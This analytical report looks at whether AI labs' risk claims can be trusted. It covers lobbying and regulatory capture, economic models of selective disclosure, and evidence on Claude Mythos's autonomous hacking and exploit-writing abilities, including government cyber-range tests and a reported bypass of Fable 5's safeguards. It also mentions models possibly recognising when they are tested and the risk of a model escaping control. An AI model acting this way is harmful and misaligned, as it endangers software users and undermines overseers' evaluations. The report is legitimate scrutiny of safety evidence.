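The capture argument is strongest when a lab warns about its competitors' products. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that labs selling closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinise open ones. Sacks and other critics said the warnings could lead to rules that entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models.

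Amodei's main argument is that once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw access, repair the safeguards or stop misuse. Supporters of open models accept this but see it as an advantage, since no single company can decide who uses the model or how.

How much a rule favours closed labs depends on what it requires. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could apply equally to open and closed models, but a requirement that the developer be able to shut down every copy of a model would rule out all open-weight models, including harmless ones. OpenAI said it wanted open models to exist within a national framework, but it did not explain how that would work.

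The labs' positions also varied more than the accusation suggests. OpenAI has released an open model itself, and a spokesperson said that Chinese progress with open models was "not an argument against openness". Part of the dispute concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's output. American officials accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models cheaply. Advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on independently built models.

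Restrictions would also make outside testing harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. A rule that caused that loss would make outside testers more dependent on the labs whose claims they want to check.

### When labs want weaker rules

Capture can also mean getting rid of rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it explains more of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades than barriers to entry do. A company that wants weaker rules has a reason to play down danger, or to persuade officials that it can be trusted to manage the danger itself.

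Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for the European Union's AI Act to include a broad exemption for open-source models and higher computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from some requirements. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had also lobbied, telling European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. By the time of his report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation.

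California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it in a public letter, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both labs were publicly warning about catastrophic risks at the time, so labs that give such warnings do not always support the strictest rules proposed.

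Even if labs are using safety rules to protect a shared position, they do not always agree on how strict the rules should be. In 2026 Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. According to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements a few weeks later.

The most revealing document so far is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon,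 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal body could do so.

The draft also required labs to test their models and hire independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the draft would override state and local rules on disclosing risks, auditing labs and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Critics doubted that the draft was strong enough.

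The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. Anthropic's version would override more state law and had weaker enforcement, and thezvi concluded that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had offered. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would give officials far more power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. But he preferred Anthropic's provisions on evaluators' access to information, and said a possible reason to limit the government's emergency powers was that a president could abuse them against a company he disliked.

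Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before making it withdraw Mythos and Fable for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic from a repeat, and would also protect other companies from arbitrary orders.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, that Congress should override state safety laws only if it sets a very strong national standard, and that the company would revise the wording on state powers. The draft kept the states' ordinary liability law in place, which partly answers Sacks's charge that the labs want government approval to replace liability.

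But Sacks said the draft's threshold of 10^25 computing operations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He could be right that the bill would restrain startups too much, even if safety advocates were also right that it would restrain Anthropic too little. A law with a low threshold for paperwork and a high threshold for blocking a model would suit a large lab quite well.

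### Do these cases meet the standard for capture?

Plenty of evidence shows that the labs try to influence regulation. Anthropic wrote a bill and took it to Congress, and it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Its aims are harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to make use of the new railway regulator instead of trying to abolish it. They argue that even this letter shows only what Olney expected, not that the railways succeeded in controlling the regulator. Sacks and the other critics have not produced a document as frank as Olney's from Anthropic or OpenAI.

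There is even less evidence that the labs have succeeded. Congress has not passed a federal AI law, and President Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology down as "negative forces". His administration has banned one lab from the Pentagon and made it suspend its best models, so that lab does not seem to control the administration. The state laws that Anthropic supported did pass, but others supported them too, and critics would have to show that they passed because of Anthropic's lobbying. In Europe, companies asked for specific exemptions and had excellent access to officials. Industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023, according to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. This access makes influence plausible, but it does not show that the companies changed the law.

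Harm to the public is the hardest part to show, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the purposes Congress has written into law, but Congress has not yet written any for frontier AI. If Congress passed a law like Anthropic's draft, researchers could check whether labs disclosed less, or faced weaker audits, than under the state rules it replaced.

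The right response to capture depends on its severity. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, and weak when the industry has made a rule less useful but the rule still does more good than harm. A testing law that favoured large labs but also prevented a serious attack would be weakly captured. Legislators could then keep the tests and exempt small companies or strengthen enforcement.

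## How much should a claim count when the lab gains from it?

If a lab gains from a claim, it is reasonable to trust the claim less, but rejecting it for that reason is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. When the evidence is the lab's word, it supports the claim only if the lab would have been less likely to make the claim had it been false. A lab that profits from the claim might have made it either way. The lab's motive matters less when outsiders run the test themselves or a software maintainer confirms a reported flaw, because they rely much less on the lab's word.

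### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an idea of how large these effects can be. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The reader also thinks there is a 90% chance that the lab will announce danger if the ability is real, and a 60% chance that it will do so if the ability isn't real, because the lab gains from the announcement. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the ability, and the lab would announce danger for 27 of them. It would also announce danger for 42 of the other 70. So 27 of the 69 announcements would be true, and an announcement should raise the reader's estimate only from 30% to 39%.

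The reader then hears from an outside tester. The table compares an independent tester with one who tends to echo the lab.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the ability is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab announces danger | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Then an independent tester confirms it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Or an echoing tester confirms it | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

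The echoing tester is slightly better at recognising a real danger, but its agreement is much weaker evidence because it often agrees when there is no danger. Its disagreement would be strong evidence against the claim. If either tester failed to confirm the claim, the reader's belief in it should fall to about 0.07.

Independent confirmation also narrows the gap between readers who disagree about how much to trust the lab. Before the test, a reader who ignored the lab's claim would still put the probability that the ability is real at 0.30, while one who trusted the lab as much as the independent tester would put it at 0.79. After the tester confirmed the claim, both would think the ability was probably real, the first at 0.79 and the second at 0.97.

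A lab's motive can make its announcement uninformative, but it can't normally make it evidence against the claim. If the lab would announce danger whether or not the model is dangerous, the reader's belief should stay at 0.30. It should fall below that only if the lab were more likely to raise the alarm about a harmless model than about a dangerous one.

### What a motive can still distort

A lab with something to gain may still choose the test, the evaluator and the results the public sees. It can make a model look dangerous by having testers attack software with some defences switched off, or make it look safe by giving testers a version with the safeguards left on. It can also hire evaluators who tend to agree with it.

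Selective publication can mislead people even when every tester is honest. Suppose the lab in the example hires three independent testers and publishes only a report that confirms its claim. If the ability isn't real, the chance that at least one of the three wrongly confirms it is 27%, compared with 10% for a single tester. Readers who didn't know that the lab had picked the report this way would be overconfident, because they would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.85 when it should be 0.70.

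*Good News and Bad News*, by the economist Paul Milgrom (1981), models a salesman who can't lie but can choose which facts to report. When the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst of those reported. Milgrom suggested that a similar model could describe a regulated firm and its regulator.

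Readers of a lab's announcement often see only a few of the results, because a system card may contain dozens and a news story may mention two. The results that favour the lab's claim are the highest scores if it says a model is dangerous and the lowest if it says the model is safe.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can still reveal a range that contains the truth, though not the exact value. The speaker can reveal more when the speaker and the listener want similar things.

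A small example shows why. Suppose a model's danger could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The lab knows the value and wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the public believed exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each, so the public would learn to ignore them. But the public can believe a lab that says only "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above it. The public's best guesses would then be the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A lab whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like the public to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Labs with less dangerous models do better by saying "low", and labs with more dangerous ones by saying "high". If the lab wanted to add 0.25 or more, even these two words would be useless.

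OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings are broad categories of this kind. Labs also have reason to use broad categories because the tests are imprecise. Still, the model suggests that readers can reasonably give some weight to a lab's general warning while distrusting an exact figure that nobody else can check.

Many of the labs' claims can hurt them later if they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies situations in which a speaker can lie but incurs a penalty for it. A lab that releases a new model every few months also has reason to build and protect a reputation for accurate reporting. This incentive is weak when the evidence stays private, because an exaggeration that nobody discovers can't damage the lab's reputation.

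### When is restraint a costly signal?

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could learn which applicants were more productive. In his example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to an employer, and each worker in another is worth 2. Education does not make them more productive, but a unit of it costs a worker in the first group 1 and a worker in the second 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

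A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 0.5 after paying for it, so they do better taking the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker would be left with 1.25, so they get the education. The employer can tell them apart because the signal costs less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

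A lab that withholds a model gives up sales. If the model is dangerous, the lab also avoids the lawsuits and bad publicity that might follow a release, so withholding it should cost the lab less overall than withholding an equally valuable harmless model. Withholding can therefore be a costly signal of danger, provided the lab could otherwise have sold the model.

This condition was in doubt when Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity startup, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but said the company probably lacked the computing power to offer the model widely (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). In May, the columnist Dave Lee wrote that this suspicion was growing as Anthropic's services had reliability problems (Lee, 2026, *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*).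 The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI also cited the theory in a memo to investors, though as a rival it had its own reason to do so. Anthropic said it had restricted Mythos purely for safety.

In June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale at less than half the price of April's Mythos preview. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic may have needed the two months between the releases to build safeguards, to make the model cheaper to run, or both. So the earlier argument that Anthropic gave up a great deal of revenue for safety holds only for the customers it could have served in April. Outsiders can't tell how many there were because they don't have records of Anthropic's spare computing capacity.

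### What can we learn from silence?

In another model, a seller's silence reveals bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are, cannot lie about it, and can choose how much to disclose. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers with better boxes each have a reason to speak up, until only those with empty boxes stay silent.

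By this reasoning, readers should assume that a model is as dangerous as the published evidence allows when a lab claims it is safe, and that it can do no more than the lab has demonstrated when the lab claims it is dangerous. But the argument depends on conditions that labs often don't meet. Buyers can count apples after the sale, but many of a lab's claims are hard or impossible for outsiders to check. Buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples, while readers may not know whether a lab has run a test. Milgrom's version has a similar limit, since full disclosure follows when the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding information.

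Labs can also have good reasons for secrecy. Details of a working cyberattack could help criminals, and details of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. A lab with strong evidence and a lab with weak evidence might both keep quiet, so readers can't tell them apart. For example, OpenAI had good reason not to name the products that Astra had broken into, whether or not the attacks were as impressive as it said. Silence is more suspicious when the result would be safe to publish, such as a total score on a standard test.

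Outside testing does not always make up for what a lab leaves unpublished. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosure is costly, better information from elsewhere can lead the original source to reveal less, sometimes leaving the audience worse off. A lab might publish fewer of its own results if it expected a government tester to publish some.

### Statements against interest

A statement counts for more when it harms the person who makes it, because they would be unlikely to make it if it were false. In the worked example, if the lab made such an announcement with probability 0.9 when it was true and only 0.1 when it was false, the announcement would raise belief from 0.30 to 0.79 instead of 0.39. But it is hard to know what is in a lab's interest.

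A lab's claims that its models are dangerous may attract investors. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion in April 2026, just after it announced Mythos, and at $965 billion by June, according to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (2026). But Anthropic's revenue was also rising very fast, so we can't attribute the higher valuation to its warnings.

Anthropic's prospectus, its document for potential investors, looks at first like a clear statement against its own interest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that risks took up almost a third of the filing and included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had 38 pages of risks. The State of AI argued that Anthropic risked little by making such warnings until it had to make them under legal liability.

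But liability can also encourage a company to list every risk it can think of, since investors may sue over one it left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. The blogger thezvi, however, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

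More specific admissions are better evidence. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft filing in which Anthropic conceded that its models' possible awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. This admission weakens Anthropic's own safety claims, which its customers and investors rely on. The draft also said that new models drive revenue, so Anthropic has a financial reason to find each model safe enough to release.

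A lab that declares its model dangerous may have to take on costly duties. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger security and safeguards once a model crosses certain thresholds. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the policy's third level of protection, after tests suggested it might help novices make biological weapons.

But a lab can weaken commitments it wrote for itself. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the fourth level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. When it released Opus 4, it had set thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests, and it said a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise.

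Governments can impose restrictions that are harder for labs to avoid. The Information reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the government had asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and would approve customers one by one. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are a less direct example, because Anthropic's own danger claims may not have caused them. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), officials reportedly acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that, to get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity.

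Safeguards can also put customers off. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions in its new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A lab may gain from a general warning about powerful AI but lose from finding that its next product has crossed a danger threshold. If the product is found to fall just short, the lab avoids the duties that crossing would trigger and can start selling, which is a reason to examine safety claims as sceptically as danger claims. Labs can also understate risk. METR concluded in November 2026 that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating.

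## Did government testers confirm what Anthropic said about Claude Mythos?

Government testers confirmed part of what Anthropic said. Britain's AISI found that Mythos could carry out long attacks without human help on simulated networks that nobody was defending. AISI's published tests did not cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Most of the evidence for that claim consists of patches, public security notices and accounts from the software's maintainers, so outsiders can check some of it without access to the model.

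### Anthropic's claims in April

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found almost all of them without human guidance.

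After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic's technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that Mythos was much better at writing exploits than the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment, though the target was a test version of one part of the browser without some of its usual defences. The post also said that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

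Anthropic therefore limited the model to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, so they could fix their own software first. It said a general release of models like Mythos would have to wait for safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected other companies to release a model with similar abilities in six to 18 months.

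More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

### AISI's first test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos before the announcement and published its results soon afterwards in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of its tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

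Each of those puzzles tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps on many machines. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI built a cyber range (a simulated company network) called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

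Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The failure was weak evidence that Mythos is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section and never reached the rest.

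AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no human defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model was also not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had told it to attack and given it network access, which a real attacker would have to get first.

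These results support Anthropic's claims that Mythos could work alone and that it was better than earlier models. They don't show whether it could find new flaws in Firefox or Linux, because AISI had designed the ranges with weaknesses for a model to find.

### The retest and GPT-5.5

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, and in May its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported much better results. The newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, luck could account for some of the improvement.

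According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing partners had been using the newer version since 7 April. AISI's first report had therefore described a weaker model than the one Anthropic had given its partners. As a result, the first independent result understated the danger, which could have happened without anyone being dishonest.

The mix-up also affected comparisons with other labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos each finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that both models averaged around 22 steps. Some readers concluded that Mythos had never been special. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that the version the partners used was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, while GPT-5.5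 was about three months ahead. The uncertainty range for Mythos was wide, at three to 13 months.

Even on those figures, Anthropic's forecast that rivals would need six to 18 months was probably too long. GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos in under a month. By early September, OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test in which Mythos had fully succeeded on about half the flaws.

Before it tested Mythos, AISI had concluded that progress was speeding up. It measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start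 of a faster trend.

AISI can't say how far above the trend Mythos is, because its test had too few hard tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI had timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, the estimate of 4.7 months for the earlier trend was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

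### What can people check without the model?

Anthropic's announcement described three examples of flaws that developers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the Linux kernel, let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The third was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anyone can read the repaired code and see that the flaws were real.

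The FFmpeg example is less alarming than it sounds. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit, but the main announcement left this out. The example still shows that the model could notice a flaw that people and software had missed for years.

For flaws that were still secret, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a hash function computes from a document. In practice, nobody can work out the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic could therefore publish the string in April and the document after developers had fixed the flaw, and readers could confirm that the company had that exact document in April. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

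The post concedes that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which could even be empty. Experts can judge whether the flaw was serious only once Anthropic reveals the file.

Anthropic now keeps a public dashboard with 7,349 of these commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If it withdraws one, the entry stays on the list with a note, so the company can't quietly drop its mistakes. But the listed dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so a sceptic would need an archived copy of the page to be sure of the timing.

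The dashboard also counts what has happened to the flaws. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings | Whose judgement it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | The models' |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Anthropic's choice of what to send |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | The firms', which Anthropic engaged |
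| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | The firms' for 1,862; the other 3,225 had no such check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | The maintainers' |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers' |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The patches are better evidence, because maintainers had to decide a report was worth acting on before they patched the flaw. They had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. This could mean that many reports were unimportant, or that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

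The figures cover every Claude model that Anthropic used for this work, so they don't show how much Mythos added. They also cover only open-source software. The claim about *every* major operating system includes Windows and macOS, and for those the public still has to rely on what Anthropic, Microsoft and Apple say.

Figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May suggest that Mythos overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. In April, human reviewers had agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those two ratings. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws it had rated high or critical would deserve the label, so Anthropic's claim of "thousands" still looks right.

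### What did the people who fixed the software think?

Several Glasswing partners were impressed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These companies were using the model for free, and Anthropic chose which of their results to feature. But Mozilla's patches are public, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser.

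The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools when Mythos examined it. Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. According to Epoch AI, curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems any better than the earlier tools had.

Both accounts can be right. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so a new tool had little left to find. Mozilla had more code, more flaws and a new reason to look for them. Mozilla also told Epoch AI's readers that it considered the model as good as elite human researchers, but that the model had not discovered any new classes of flaw.

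### The sceptics' case

AISLE, a security startup, said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, those examples are poor evidence that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws. One could reply that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, since a tester who already knows the answer can point a model at the right code. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on about a thousand searches of OpenBSD. The successful one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which it would be.

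The money spent on searching is a more serious problem for Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Mythos came with up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might also have found many of these flaws if somebody had paid for that much searching. A fair test would give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then compare what they found.

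Other sceptics doubted Anthropic's honesty. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* examined the public record of a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The security notice credited an Anthropic researcher using "Claude", without saying which version. Weeks earlier, the same research team had published a paper about using what appeared to be Opus 4.6 to find flaws. The post suggested that Anthropic was crediting its new model with an older one's work. A later update said that the researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had confirmed by email that he had used Mythos, which had been available inside the company since 24 February.

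That answers the specific accusation, but it rests only on Anthropic's word. The blog's timeline also shows that three days after the notice, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, an outside group asked Claude to write an exploit for the flaw and got one. This is awkward for Anthropic because an older model may have been good enough for that step once the flaw was public.

The evidence for a leap is much stronger for exploits in general. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 since-repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos reached the top level, the ability to run any code, on 21 of them. No other model managed this with the same tools, though one managed it twice with its own tools. On ExploitGym,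 a set of 898 flaws that several universities assembled, Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

Anthropic staff ran these Mythos trials themselves. For ExploitBench, they gave the full records to the researchers, who checked them, and a program scored the exploits. This is weaker evidence than a test run by outsiders, but it would be hard to fake. The ExploitGym comparison also had the software's main defences switched off.

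Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Mythos may have helped defenders mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Epoch AI thought the model's abilities were not "just hype".

Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several tests, and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a reasonable argument against the most frightening predictions. It is weaker evidence that Mythos would be safe to release without restrictions, because OpenAI kept strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered looser ones only to vetted defenders.

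| Anthropic's claim | What outsiders confirmed | What they have not tested | What no test could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds serious unknown flaws in major software | Maintainers have patched hundreds of flaws found by Claude models | Whether older models would find as many on the same budget | How many of them attackers would have found anyway |
| It writes exploits far better than earlier models | Large leads on two university benchmarks, in trials that Anthropic ran | Most of the exploits that Anthropic keeps secret | How often criminals would succeed with it |
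| It needs almost no human help | AISI saw it take over a simulated network after getting access | Networks with active defenders | How quickly real defenders would adapt |
| People without security training can use it | Nothing beyond Anthropic's own account | Beginners with the model against beginners without it | How many beginners would want to attack anyone |
| It was too risky for general release | Some of the abilities behind the worry | What the public would have done with it | How much risk is acceptable |
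| Rivals were six to 18 months behind | GPT-5.5 came close within a month | A full comparison with the partners' version | Nothing, since events have answered it |

### The export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and put the public version, Fable 5, on general sale with filters that passed risky requests about computer security to a weaker model. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It now said it had built them. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them for a wide range of harmful requests.

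According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. That evening the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

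The government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no details, and that the demonstration Anthropic had seen involved a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including a small one of its own, could do the same.

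Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research report, agreed with Anthropic. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, such as writing tests to check that a fix worked. Anthropic had given her the report, but her own reputation was at risk if she was wrong about it. Dozens of experts then signed an open letter calling for Fable's return. They wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been doing this at a superhuman level since the previous year.

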